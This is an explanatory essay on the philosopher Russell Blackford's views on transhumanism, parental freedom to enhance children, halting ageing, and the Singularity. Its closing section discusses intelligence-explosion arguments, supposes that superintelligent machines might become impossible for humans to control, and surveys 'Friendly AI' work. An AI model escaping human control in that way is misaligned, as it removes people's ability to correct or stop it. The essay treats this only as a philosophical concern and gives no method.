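# Russell Blackford on transhumanism and the Singularity

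## What transhumanism claims, and whether Blackford counts himself a transhumanist

Russell Blackford is an Australian philosopher and critic who has written about technological human enhancement since the late 1990s. He has doctorates in English literature from the University of Newcastle in New South Wales and in philosophy from Monash University, and a law degree from the University of Melbourne. He has also published novels, short stories and science fiction criticism. He was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* from 2008 to 2021, according to a biography from Babeș-Bolyai University. The journal has close ties to the transhumanist movement. His books on enhancement include *Humanity Enhanced* (2014), about genetic choice in liberal democracies, and *At the Dawn of a Great Transition* (2021), about changes that would take people far beyond present human limits.

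Transhumanism is both the view that it is desirable to use technology to raise human capacities and lengthen life, and the movement around that view. Most transhumanists expect the process to end in posthumans, beings descended from or continuous with humans but with far greater capacities. The British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal speculated along these lines in the 1920s, and the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. Blackford's *A Transhuman Future*, an essay for *The Philosophers' Magazine*, dates the organised movement to the 1970s and 1980s, when the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, lectured in Los Angeles. The futurist George Dvorsky, writing for Gizmodo, thinks the movement became cohesive only in the 1990s, once its scattered members found each other on the internet.

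Some transhumanists hold more dramatic beliefs, such as that the Singularity is coming or that mind uploading will be possible. The Singularity is a predicted near-future burst of technological change whose aftermath nobody can foresee. In most versions, artificial intelligence causes it by improving itself until it becomes a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human across intellectual tasks. Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Bioconservatives, by contrast, oppose using technology to alter human nature or capacities.

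### The essential idea

Blackford thinks critics of transhumanism usually attack its dramatic beliefs and leave its main one alone. In *Trite Truths About Technology* (2009), a reply to the theologian Ted Peters, he described transhumanism's "essential idea" as the view that it would be good to use new technology to make people more capable in body and mind, and to change them in other ways that benefit them, but only "within certain limits that require investigation". He judged this view defensible and said he had never met a promising argument against it.

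Blackford does not say where the limits lie, how fast the changes should come, where they might end, or whether governments should speed them up or slow them down. He regards these as questions for debate among people who already accept the essential idea. Someone who would allow little beyond coffee and vaccination could accept it, and so could someone who would allow whole galaxies to be turned into conscious matter, a scheme Blackford mentions as being at the far extreme of the movement.

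Blackford has been fairly consistent about which ideas he leaves out of transhumanism. In September 2006, after some months as a volunteer helping to maintain Wikipedia's article on transhumanism, he complained that it gave too much room to objections against projects that a transhumanist need not support. His examples were fully conscious AI, mind uploading, human-animal hybrids, and "uplifting", which means raising the intelligence of other animals to something like the human level. He had "substantial reservations" about all of them. One reason was that unique non-human persons might face lives of alienation and loneliness. In *On the baggage of transhumanism* (2009), a guest post on Dvorsky's blog, he said he was also sceptical about the Singularity and about the idea that biological evolution has an inevitable direction, which he thinks many transhumanists believe. He argued elsewhere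 that natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in a given environment, which does not guarantee that organisms grow more complex on average.

### How much the definition excludes

Blackford wrote in 2006 that, with all that removed, "we should all be transhumanists". He meant this as a recommendation, but it can equally be read as an objection, since a name that fits nearly everyone is not much use.

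In a 2004 essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to enhancement, Blackford called the contraceptive pill the first great transhumanist technology that society had embraced, because it alters a healthy body to give its user more control. Mary Harrington, a writer hostile to transhumanism, agrees about the Pill and reasons, in a passage quoted in MercatorNet's *Are you just an 'ape-brained meatsack'*, that nearly every adult woman in the developed world must then be a transhumanist. But welcoming one enhancement does not commit a woman to the general idea, since she can take the Pill and still think it wrong to edit embryos for intelligence. Harrington is right, though, that the enhancement Blackford wants to defend is already ordinary practice.

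The essential idea separates transhumanists from people who simply favour medical progress if therapy and enhancement are different things. The philosopher Walter Glannon, whom Blackford discusses in the 2004 essay, accepts gene therapy in principle but rejects genetic enhancement, so he is clearly not a transhumanist by this test. But Blackford himself thinks the distinction is clear only in some cases. Replying to readers under his blog post *Transhumanism and the future of humanity* (2008), he argued that treating a failing heart is therapy in any society that understands how animals work, while giving a healthy athlete a drug to strengthen her heart for competition is enhancement. He thought vaccination was arguable either way. And if doctors could keep a person's organs working like those of a fit thirty-year-old, we might know every fact about the treatment and still have no settled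 answer about whether it was therapy or enhancement.

That last example matters most, because longer life is close to the centre of what transhumanists want. Michael Kowalik discusses the same difficulty in medicine in *Is transhumanism a health problem?* (2021). He writes that medicine measures health against the anatomy and functioning typical of our species, which transhumanists propose to augment. He argues that this clash also undermines the rationale for some common medical interventions. A definition that relies on the distinction between therapy and enhancement will be vague wherever that distinction is vague.

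Blackford's essential idea states a position in the debate over enhancement, but it would make a poor test of who is a transhumanist, because it excludes few people besides opponents of enhancement. John Harris, an influential British bioethicist, defends enhancement but does not call himself a transhumanist, and Blackford acknowledged in 2006 that many secular bioethicists favour the movement's more moderate proposals without identifying with it. Other definitions are narrower. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, includes policy in his. According to his *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), transhumanists hold that enhancements should be widely available, that individuals should have broad discretion in using them, and that parents should normally have a say over their children's. Someone could accept Blackford's essential idea but object to the part about parents.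 A critic writing for Oxford University Press (2021) takes the defining feature to be "radical" elevation of selected capacities, above all rationality.

### The transition to the posthuman

Blackford sometimes defines transhumanism more fully. In *The Great Transition: Ideas and Anxieties*, his chapter in Max More and Natasha Vita-More's anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), he gives it two core ideas: that present-day humans are a bridge between historical humanity and posthumans, and that this passage, the "Great Transition", is something to welcome. A doctor can approve of the Pill without believing either, so this definition does pick out a distinct group. It also goes further than the essential idea by adding a forecast and a judgment about where the changes lead.

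Blackford makes the forecast plausible by describing a series of small steps, somewhere along which a tool becomes part of its user. Technology used to extend the body from outside, but now it is moving inside, first with the Pill, then with laser surgery that gives better than normal sight, and then with prosthetic limbs that might outdo natural ones for some purposes. The series ends with the Braincaps of Arthur C. Clarke's novel *3001*, custom-made devices that mesh with the wearer's brain through microscopic tendrils.

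Blackford first addresses the suspicion that posthumans would be different from us but no better. He replies that good health and intelligence help people pursue almost any aim they have, including helping others. He does not claim that some ways of functioning are better in an absolute sense. One can imagine a world where a mad dictator's police hunt down the healthy, but in realistic circumstances most people have good reason to want better health and greater intelligence.

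He then turns to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who had asked, in a different context, whether people should want to transcend humanity at all. Nussbaum approves of "internal transcendence", her term for the struggle against hunger, disease and early death, but she opposes the wish to leave human life behind altogether. She argues that a life without death or vulnerability would not be good for beings like us, and that we could not keep our identities while living it. Blackford grants, for argument's sake, that such a life would not suit us as we are. But he replies that we might reach it through a series of changes, each of which would be natural to want given what the previous one had made us. He points out that an adult's life would not have suited him at four or five either, but he grew into it while remaining the same person, and it was then a good life for him.

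The comparison answers Nussbaum's claim that no such life could be good for someone who began as a human being. It gives weaker support to the decision to become posthuman, because children grow up among adults who can tell them something about adulthood, while nobody has become posthuman and can tell us about that. Each step might look attractive from the one before, yet the whole series could lead somewhere that nobody at the start had reason to choose.

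### Answers about the label

Blackford's willingness to call himself a transhumanist has varied more than his opinions have. In the 2004 essay he recalled that he had declined the name after a brief period of enthusiasm, and he admitted to "some residual discomfort" with it. He was uncomfortable partly because of the movement's nerdy aura and its narrow appeal to, as he put it, young white males with computers. He was more bothered that many educated people connected any talk of improving the species with Nazi eugenics, and so saw transhumanists as naive at best.

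Blackford joined the movement anyway ("Count me in," he concluded), for a political reason. The debate over human cloning had persuaded him that arguments from individual liberty no longer carried much weight with legislators, so he looked for another kind of protection. The philosopher Susan Mendus had argued, developing John Locke's case for religious toleration, that a state acts irrationally when it tries to stamp out beliefs that very large numbers of people hold strongly. Blackford thought gay rights campaigners had reached that level of support in Western countries and that transhumanists should try to do the same, which required prominent people to identify themselves publicly as transhumanists. He also thought they should work for a more equal society, so that enhancement would not widen the gap between rich and poor, even at the risk of alienating the movement's libertarians.

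Two years later he saw no reason to recant. He sounded more detached in March 2008, when he submitted an abstract for a philosophy conference in which he recommended cautiously accepting parts of the transhumanist programme and rejecting others. In January 2009 he wrote that accepting the essential idea was "arguably" enough to make him a transhumanist, and that if so he was "a very conservative one as transhumanists go". In his reply to Peters, published the next month, he was ambivalent about the label because he saw force in the considerations on each side.

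*A Transhuman Future* is undated, but Blackford treats *The Transhumanist Reader* as new in it and his author's note lists *Humanity Enhanced*, so it dates from 2013 or 2014. In it he expects science to find new ways to enhance people, accepts "in a general way" that this is desirable, and finds the transhumanist thesis "plausible, even attractive" when stated generally enough. He does not say whether he is a transhumanist. Over the decade his support for the essential idea had barely changed, and he had mostly changed his mind about how useful the word was.

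### The quarrel over the word

The best case against the word "transhumanism" came from Greg Egan, an Australian science fiction novelist who shared most of Blackford's outlook. Egan's characters often live as software, and Blackford had reviewed his novel *Schild's Ladder* in *Post-human Futures* (2002). In 2008 Blackford asked on his blog whether the term carried too much baggage, and reprinted a piece from 2004, probably the "Count me in" essay. Egan replied in the comments that he treated the self-description as "a useful filter to identify crackpots". He conceded that this might be unfair to a tiny proportion of people, and advised them to find a better name, or do without one, unless they wanted to sink with "the whole drooling sub-Nietzschean mob". James Hughes and other well-known transhumanists joined in at length, and the argument spread to other forums before it died down.

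Egan's objection is about what people infer from the word "transhumanist", so Blackford's careful definition does not answer it. If most people associate the word with the Singularity, someone who uses it in the thin sense has to begin every conversation by explaining that they don't mean that. Blackford partly came to share this view. When the World Transhumanist Association began trading as Humanity+, partly to escape the old name's associations, he supported the change.

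Dale Carrico had made a different complaint on the IEET's site in 2004. He could find nothing in transhumanism comprehensive or systematic enough to count as a worldview, and he suspected that some people used the name to feel that they belonged when they should have been thinking about outcomes. Blackford agrees that there is no system, but he takes the disagreement inside the movement as a sign of intellectual health. He hopes to preserve roughly what puzzled Carrico, which was solidarity without a shared doctrine.

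Others wanted the name to mean more. Around the turn of 2009 the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a new group active in online virtual worlds whose governing body included several prominent transhumanists, issued a manifesto called "YES! to Transhumanism". The group rejected the suggestion that transhumanist organisations should put today's problems first and become "nice, soft spoken, moderate" social clubs. It wrote that transhumanists had always sought to free themselves from every biological limitation and to reach the stars, and that it would stand by the "undiluted, unadulterated, uncompromising original core".

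Blackford came across the manifesto on the day he posted his own piece about baggage, and answered it in *On the Yes! statement by the Order of Cosmic Engineers*. He objected to a large organisation so narrow that it welcomed only people who subscribed to a body of doctrine. He predicted that such a movement would have no influence on the real world and that many sympathisers would do their work outside it. He did not want the movement to be polite, however. He listed some of his own unfashionable opinions, including fiscal conservatism, forthright atheism and opposition to laws against religious vilification, and hoped that others would be just as outspoken. He would rather argue alongside Harris about therapeutic cloning than alongside someone who hoped to become a planet-sized brain in the outer solar system, but as a journal editor he invited the radicals to submit their visions in the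 most rigorous form they could manage.

The Order has a point about the history. Bernal and FM-2030 wanted much more than better medicine, and a definition that treats their ambitions as optional describes what Blackford finds defensible in the tradition better than what drew people to it.

### The danger of a new orthodoxy

Blackford wanted the movement to be broad partly for the sake of influence and partly to guard against dogma. Near the end of *The Great Transition* he warns against systems of thought that claim the backing of "God or History", such as the French Revolution, communism and the persecuting churches. When people believe that history demands an enormous change, and that everything depends on it, terrible means begin to look justified. He notes that no one has ever gone to prison or the stake in the name of transhumanism. Its adherents have no creed and no hell, and most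 are liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, or outright libertarians, who think people may choose to change themselves but may not impose change on others. But some promise a heaven on earth, and because the movement is young, such promises could still harden into dogma. In *A Transhuman Future* he names this as his main concern about the movement, ahead of the usual charges of naivety, and finds something "apocalyptic and cultish" in the writings that promise a rapid leap to vastly longer lives and an end to scarcity.

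The worry has some basis, although the historical comparison is loose because the Jacobins and the communist parties, unlike transhumanists, controlled states. *The Politics of Transhumanism*, an essay sympathetic to the movement, discusses how transhumanists reacted when a small group of neo-Nazis tried to attach themselves to it, and urges a clearer commitment to liberal democratic institutions. Blackford relies on the reassurance that enhancement would remain a matter of personal choice, but the critic writing for Oxford University Press doubts even this, because transhumanists' own arguments give incompatible pictures of personal autonomy.

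This is in some tension with Blackford's 2004 essay, in which he wanted transhumanism to become too popular to suppress. The argument he borrowed from Mendus works because popular beliefs take a strong hold on people's minds, but that hold also makes an orthodoxy dangerous. He had some sense of the problem at the time, since he asked how he could be sure he would still be pleased to belong to the movement in ten, twenty or fifty years. His answer then was to make it inclusive and egalitarian. In 2013 he answered that transhumanists must examine themselves and resist their own "temptations to illiberalism", which relies on the people most likely to need the safeguard to apply it themselves.

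## Freedom to enhance, and the case for going step by step

In *Humanity Enhanced* (2014), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at Monash, Blackford argued for leaving people free to enhance. The book is about three technologies that give parents some choice over their children's genes: reproductive cloning, genetic testing of IVF embryos before implantation, and genetic engineering of embryos. Blackford thinks rich democracies have reacted to these with something like moral panic, and that we should worry more about the damage this reaction does to liberal tolerance than about the technologies.

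### What could justify a ban

According to BioNews' review of *Humanity Enhanced*, Blackford starts from the view that the state should not try to make people virtuous, or enforce a moral system merely because most voters hold it. A ban on a technology needs some other justification, most obviously that the technology harms someone.

It is hard to say that a couple who choose one embryo over another have made the resulting child worse off, because that child would otherwise never have lived. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Editing an embryo's DNA is different, because the same child would presumably have existed without the edit. A botched edit could harm her, and a good one could benefit her. On beneficial edits, Blackford goes further than most defenders of parental freedom would. According to the publisher's summary of *Humanity Enhanced*, he thinks it would sometimes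 be right to put pressure on parents to modify their embryos. Mcdowell-Naylor (2016), reviewing the book in *Political Studies Review*, finds an argument from liberal equality to compulsory enhancement in its third chapter.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects that genetic engineering would take away a child's right to an open future. According to the Progress Educational Trust's review of *Humanity Enhanced*, Blackford replies that upbringing and circumstances already settle much of a child's future. The reviewer adds that parents sign their children up for sports teams and music lessons. But a child cannot give up her genes as she can give up music lessons. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, argues that many liberal critics misconstrue Habermas, who attaches special importance to a person's body and social surroundings. Pugh still thinks that supporters of enhancement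 can answer him. Blackford gives some weight to Habermas's concerns but doubts that they are strong enough to support a ban.

Blackford is less impressed by appeals to the natural order. The philosopher Stephen Holland argues that genetic technologies could disturb the background conditions of human choice and so make people's lives less meaningful. Blackford does not think this threat is large enough to override the ordinary presumption in favour of liberty. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that someone who loses her authenticity or human nature may harm herself but does not necessarily harm anyone else, which makes such arguments poor grounds for a law. Mcdowell-Naylor complains that Blackford avoids the deeper questions about human nature. That is fair about this book, though Blackford took them up later.

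Blackford accepts that unequal access would be a problem, but he blames the way societies distribute goods in general. He asks why genes should get special scrutiny when parents already use their money and position to help their children. According to the Progress Educational Trust's reviewer, he rejects the view, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that inequality is acceptable if the worst-off gain from it. He hopes instead that democracies will restrict capitalist competition, which the reviewer calls "unlikely". Blackford's comparison shows that critics are inconsistent if they object only to genetic advantages, but adding an advantage that children could inherit might still do further harm.

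Blackford concludes that governments should regulate only when the case is compelling, define any restriction narrowly, prefer revisable guidelines to sweeping statutes, and avoid moral condemnation. The BioNews reviewer thinks this focuses too much on the individual and neglects how much people depend on one another. This objection is stronger when the changes are large enough to alter how people relate to each other.

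### Reasons to want more than we have

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who supports some enhancement, distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement raises capacities to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, while radical enhancement raises them far beyond that. For example, extending a life to 122 years, the age at which the Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment died in 1997, would be moderate, but extending it to a thousand would be radical.

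In *At the Dawn of a Great Transition* (2021) and *Destiny and Desire*, a paper from later that year, Blackford asks whether we should want radical enhancement. In the paper, he often returns to treatments that would halt or drastically slow senescence, the decline of bodily and mental capacities with age.

His first premise is that dissatisfaction with human limits is reasonable. Blackford thinks ageing is reason enough for it, though some critics, such as Michael Hauskeller, suspect a hatred of humanity behind it. He says we function near our peak for about two decades, from our late teens to our late thirties, and then decline, which, like death, stops us from doing things we used to do and enjoy. He had been blunter in a 2012 talk at Yale, excerpted in his blog post *Saturday self-promotion* (2016), where he called ageing "a kind of routine impoverishment of life" and pointed out that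 giving up on life extension would not let anyone keep an undiminished life.

Next he argues that we owe nothing to evolution. Natural selection has little effect on bodies after they have reproduced, so it does not remove genes that harm us late in life. On most scientific accounts, aging is a side effect of this and serves no purpose. Blackford follows the philosopher Allen Buchanan in thinking that we can judge some parts of human nature good and others bad, and may change the bad parts if this does not endanger the good ones. That condition is hard to meet, since a body that nobody designed may depend on its flaws in ways that nobody has noticed. This is a reason to be careful, but it does not oblige us to leave ourselves unchanged.

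Some transhumanists think we have a duty to do the opposite. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), Ted Chu urges humanity to serve cosmic evolution by creating "cosmic beings", non-biological successors that would continue to evolve without us. He values human happiness and peace only as means to this end. Blackford asks where such an obligation could come from. Human laws and moral systems do not contain it, few people want what Chu wants, and Chu himself does not believe in a God who gives commands. Blackford doubts that it makes sense to speak of a goal that binds us whatever we desire. Many philosophers disagree, but they would still need to show that cosmic evolution is such a goal. The case for halting senescence does not depend on a goal of this kind, because people have ordinary reasons to want to stay healthy.

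Agar also rejects values that bind everyone regardless of what they care about, but he draws a more conservative conclusion. He thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for one species but not for another, so humans should judge enhancements by human standards. Blackford replies that humans share only a fairly thin set of values, such as security and love for their kin, and disagree about much of the rest. Even if the shared set is richer, it may include a wish to escape our limits and need not include a wish to remain human.

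Agar expects radical enhancement to create a new species, because enhanced and unenhanced people would stop having children together. Blackford doubts this. Ageless people might tend to marry one another, as rich people in Hollywood do, without cutting themselves off from everyone else. He is more worried that humans and posthumans might stop feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, which could lead to civil strife.

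### Boredom and the fear of death

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal person would sooner or later become unbearably bored. Blackford cites Martha Nussbaum's suggestion that this argument may reflect Williams's temperament more than the nature of immortality, and he is impressed by three replies in Richard Momeyer's *Confronting Death* (1988). Momeyer argues that the world is so varied that we need never run out of new experiences, and that repetition does not always bore us, since hunger and sexual desire renew themselves. He adds that we should not assume these drives would fade, because they fade now through ageing, which an anti-ageing treatment would stop. These replies don't prove that nobody would eventually get bored, but the possibility of boredom after a thousand years is a weak reason to accept frailty at eighty.

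Agar is also sceptical about boredom. But he and Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of life extension, both predict that people who didn't age would become extremely afraid of dying. Davies (2017) explains the reasoning in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*. Death is bad in proportion to the good life it takes away, so an ageless person has more to lose whenever she crosses a road. Suppose a trip to the cinema carries a one-in-ten-million chance of death. On average, that risk takes about two minutes of life from someone with forty years left, and almost an hour from someone with a thousand. The film is no better for the second person, so if lives get long enough, the trip stops being worth the risk. Agar therefore expects ageless people to stay at home.

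Blackford calls this speculative and suggests that de Grey's own fear of driving may be a personal quirk. Davies answers more fully that people do not calculate risks like this now and probably would not start. That predicts how people would behave but leaves open whether they ought to start. On the figures above, though, someone who went to the cinema every week for a thousand years would see 52,000 films at a total risk of about half a per cent. The total risk from driving and climbing would be higher, so the ageless might have good reason to be careful but little reason to become recluses.

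### Agar's case at its strongest

Boredom and terror would be bad by almost anyone's standards, but Agar's main argument concerns people who end up content. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace humans with "pod people", who have no emotions and do not miss having them. Someone who became a pod person would approve of the change afterwards, but Agar thinks it would still have been a mistake. He regards radical enhancement as a transformative choice, one that changes the values by which the chooser will later judge it. If he is right, the chooser's later satisfaction is poor evidence that she chose well.

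He gives examples from radical cognitive enhancement. If a woman becomes far more intelligent than her husband, the interests they shared may seem childish to her. If both of them enhance, they may develop new interests and grow apart. And if more intelligence is always better, they may keep enhancing forever and never reach the settled maturity in which adults make lasting plans. Davies thinks some of this is too gloomy. A couple who love music will probably still love it, and very clever people still enjoy food, sex and travel. But he accepts that many of us have a real, though not decisive, reason to avoid changes that threaten the particular relationships we have.

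Davies also shows that the argument works without Agar's claims about species. A young radical might reasonably try to avoid becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalists are human and she would be happy as one. Blackford's objections to universal human values do not defeat this version, because it relies only on what a particular person cares about now.

Radical enhancement could also harm people who are not enhanced. In a book review for the journal that Blackford edited, Bronstein (2010) reports Agar's fear that people with many more years of life at stake would see good reasons to experiment medically on ordinary humans. She adds that the world's poor, who often cannot get treatment for malaria, would have no choice about whether to enhance. Agar wants defenders of radical enhancement to show that they can avoid such outcomes before anyone proceeds.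 He summarised his case in the same journal in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), and was curious to see how its readers would react.

But Agar wrote in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014) that his argument about identity gives "no grounds for rejecting radical life extension". Davies likewise thinks the worry about losing touch with what we love has some force against radical cognitive enhancement but little against halting senescence. A woman whose body stays thirty can keep her mind, her tastes and her marriage. Halting senescence is therefore an easier case for Blackford than a large increase in intelligence.

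### Aspiration and adventure

Blackford agrees that radical enhancement would be a transformative choice, but points out that people make such choices all the time. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that they will come to care about different things. They can do this because their present values already include some openness to new ones.

He then uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure to explain what is unusual about radical enhancement. A medical student has an aspiration, because she has seen doctors at work, can ask them about it, and has some idea of the person she will become. A young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure, with no particular result in mind. Blackford thinks that the first people to choose radical enhancement would be adventurers, and would face more danger than most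 adventurers because they would have no role models. His earlier comparison with growing up did not address this difficulty, but in *Destiny and Desire* he treats it as a reason to hesitate.

Whole societies have made transformative choices too, often without an example to follow, and Blackford does not think that novelty alone should stop them. He is more concerned about the scale and possible speed of the change. He concludes that people must go through moderate enhancement to reach radical enhancement, repeatedly taking stock so that they can decide whether to continue. He compares the work to building a medieval cathedral, which no single generation could finish.

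This is more cautious than his Yale talk, where he expected radical changes to take generations anyway, giving people time to adapt, and saw no reason "to step on the brake". By 2021 he thought we should choose a gradual pace.

Blackford's method suggests a sequence for treating ageing, though he does not set one out himself. Doctors would first try to keep people fit up to ages that a few humans already reach. Before anyone tried to go much further, researchers would find out whether the treated had become fearful or bored, whether poor people were getting the treatment, and how families and careers had changed. The wait could be long, since nobody can learn what it is like to live for 150 years until somebody does it. But even a treatment that stopped ageing completely would change a person's life gradually, so it would avoid some of the shock that Blackford, like Agar, expects from abrupt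 change.

If we went slowly, some people would die of old age while others assessed the progress so far. The cathedral comparison obscures this, since the slow pace of the work did not kill the masons who died before the cathedral was finished. Blackford's own description of ageing makes the delay harder to justify.

It is also unclear who could enforce a stepwise policy. An adult who wants to skip the moderate stages and stop ageing now can appeal to *Humanity Enhanced*, under which the state needs a compelling case before it interferes. The risk to herself does not seem to be enough, so Blackford would have to argue that others would be harmed if many people did the same, perhaps because it would destroy the empathy between the enhanced and everyone else. Such harm is possible but hard to predict, and he is usually suspicious of bans that rest on speculation. His preference for revisable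 guidelines fits a stepwise policy well, but it does not settle what to do about people who refuse to wait.

### Whose values would a later stocktake protect?

Small steps do have an advantage over one large one, because someone who has taken a single step still shares most of her values with people who have not, and can describe it to them in terms they understand. Each step can therefore provide role models for the next, and the adventure gradually becomes more like an aspiration. Stocktakes would also reveal failures that anyone would recognise, such as dangerous side effects or widespread misery.

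They offer less protection against a slow change in values. People who take stock after the fifth step will judge it by values that the first four helped to form, so there may be nobody left who shares any objection we would have had. Agar made this point in his letter to the philosopher John Danaher, arguing that becoming demented slowly is less frightening than becoming demented overnight, but that we should try to prevent it either way. Davies imagines a young couple in love who go into politics and over the years come to stay together only for appearances. They end up regarding their early love as naive. No single step need have been regrettable, yet if they had foreseen the result, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

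Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, defends much the same route as Blackford and spells out more of the conditions. Each enhancement must be moderate relative to the recipient's starting point, some must come before birth or in early childhood, before people have formed settled values, and every generation may stop the process. This protects each person from a sudden break with her past. But Brennan concedes that the people at the end of the process might care as little about us as we do about *Homo erectus*, and accepts that loss for the sake of improvement. Anyone who shares Agar's worry will not be satisfied if the change is an improvement only by those people's standards.

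Blackford could reply that values have always changed. He observes that if our ancestors had foreseen the weakening of sexual taboos, or of many old reasons for going to war, they might have prevented both changes. We are glad they did not, but we judge this by our own standards, just as pod people are content by theirs. A review of Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* compares enhancement to computers, which have already raised our intellectual powers far beyond what anyone in the eighteenth century could manage. Someone who had foreseen computers then might have condemned them as radical enhancement. The comparison is a good warning against treating present limits as permanent, but people who use computers still fall in love and read Jane Austen, whereas Agar fears changes that would leave them with no wish to do either.

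Blackford's better answer is that most of us do not want our values to stay exactly as they are. He is right, but a person can welcome new tastes and opinions and still hope that her descendants will love their children. Blackford has a similar hope, since he insists that enhancement must not undermine our empathy for one another or the social bonds that rest on it. He also finds it plausible that we can only choose by the values we have now. If so, we have to judge both whether the next step is safe and where the whole path seems to be leading. The stocktakes then need at least one standard that we set in advance, though later generations could still abandon it.

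Halting senescence might make that less likely. Some of the people who took the first step would still be alive at the later stocktakes and could say what had mattered to them at the start, although their own values would have changed too. If genetic or cognitive enhancement came over many generations without longer lives, no one who remembered the start would still be alive.

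## The Singularity, superintelligent machines and uploaded minds

Blackford's plan for enhancing people step by step assumes that they will have time to assess the results as they go, which the Singularity might not allow. He doubts that the Singularity is coming, but he has long been interested in the idea. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Russell Blackford*, an undated profile from his years at Monash, lists "Singularity Shadow" among his articles for the Australian magazine *Quadrant*, and computer superintelligence among the subjects he covered there. In September 2006 he spoke at RMIT University in Melbourne about the version of the Singularity that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised. In *Intelligence Unbound*, Blackford and Damien Broderick (2014) collected 21 chapters on machine intelligence and mind uploading.

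### Four claims under one name

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces the basic argument to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same in turn, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "imminent" and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth.

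People who say that the Singularity is coming usually mean at least four things: that technology will transform human capacities, that superintelligence is possible, that it will arrive suddenly, and that it will arrive soon. Someone can accept some of these claims without accepting them all. They might think superintelligence is possible but centuries away, or expect it to emerge soon but gradually.

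In his essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Blackford expects technology to transform human capacities with or without a Singularity. He asks why research on enhancement, if it goes on for long enough, wouldn't eventually produce people very different from us. The publisher's description of his book *At the Dawn of a Great Transition* (2021) suggests that the technology for radical enhancement may arrive "some time this century".

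Blackford leaves open whether superintelligence is possible. In the essay, he writes that self-improving AI "might, in theory" lead to beings far cleverer than we are, and he discusses what would follow "if these beings ever do come into existence".

Blackford is most doubtful that the change would be sudden. The Singularity is his main example of what he finds "apocalyptic and cultish" in some transhumanist writing. He suggests that new technologies might instead change us cumulatively, as electricity, cars, the Pill and the internet changed the societies that adopted them. Those changes were enormous, but people lived through them without losing all sense of what might come next.

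Blackford's tone on whether the Singularity will happen soon has shifted. In 2009 he called himself a sceptic about the Singularity and insisted that transhumanism did not depend on creating posthumans within a few decades. By 2014, in his introduction to the anthology, he thought that radical outcomes "may not be far away" and noted that many people felt everything was about to change. He was reporting a mood more than making a forecast, but he did not dismiss it.

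### Would it be sudden?

The 2009 post and the magazine essay contain little argument against the Singularity, but some transhumanists and their allies have argued against it in more detail. *The Transhumanist Reader*, which contains Blackford's chapter on the Great Transition, also includes a discussion of Vinge's idea by Brin, Chislenko and several others. One of them, the anthology's co-editor Max More, thinks the Singularity combines technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". So Blackford's complaint about apocalyptic thinking was already familiar inside the movement.

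More is certain that AI will eventually reach human level, but he doubts that superintelligence would follow immediately. Engineers could speed up a human-level machine, but it would still have to wait for experimental results and work with slower minds. Vinge himself had conceded that a dog that thought very fast still could not play chess.

The economist Robin Hanson questions the argument for an intelligence explosion. As a made-up example, suppose an AI needs a month to make itself 1 per cent smarter, that this lets it work 1 per cent faster, and that the next improvement is no harder than the last. Each improvement then takes slightly less time than the one before, and the AI would complete infinitely many in about eight and a half years. Hanson objects that engineers make the easiest improvements first. If each improvement is 1 per cent harder than the last, the added difficulty cancels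 out the added speed, and the AI improves by a steady 1 per cent a month. If each is 2 per cent harder, progress slows down. Hanson also points out that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every year and a half.

This shows that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, but it does not establish how quickly the steps get harder. Even steady improvement would make a large difference, since an AI that improved by 1 per cent a month would be more than three times as capable after ten years.

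Hanson also rejects Vinge's view that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish do not understand us because they apparently cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can, and already know a good deal about how minds work. Hanson therefore expects the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than completely unforeseeable past a certain point. But understanding in general terms how a superintelligence works might not be enough to predict what it will do, let alone stop it.

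### Friendly machines

In The Philosophers' Magazine, Blackford grants that superintelligent machines, if they ever exist, might be impossible to control. He jokes, "let us hope that our new computer overlords turn out to be friendly!" He also describes how transhumanists were then trying to make that more likely through "Friendly AI" research, by working out what benevolence and human sympathy are and how to program them into the deepest levels of a machine's design. Blackford does not predict whether they will succeed, but he values the work at least for bringing moral philosophers and cognitive scientists into the same discussion.

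Blackford's light tone would suit someone who thinks the danger is remote. But the problem of controlling superintelligent machines does not depend on a sudden Singularity. Machines that overtook us over thirty years might be as hard to control as machines that did it in a week. The slower pace would give us more time to notice mistakes, but this would help only if we could still correct them.

In his introduction to the anthology, Broderick asks whether making an intelligent machine obedient would be a form of slavery, a question Blackford's essay does not address. A machine designed to be friendly might escape this objection because it would want to help, but someone would have to decide what it should want. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Intelligence Unbound*, the contributors Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt favour developing AI as open-source software so that people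 can decide democratically which values to give it.

### Two introductions

Blackford and Broderick each wrote an introduction to their anthology, and they differ about how far to trust forecasts. Broderick published *The Spike*, an early book about the Singularity, in 1997. He thinks engineers will probably build machines that perform "up to and beyond the highest levels of human ability" within 25 to 100 years, or between about 2039 and 2114.

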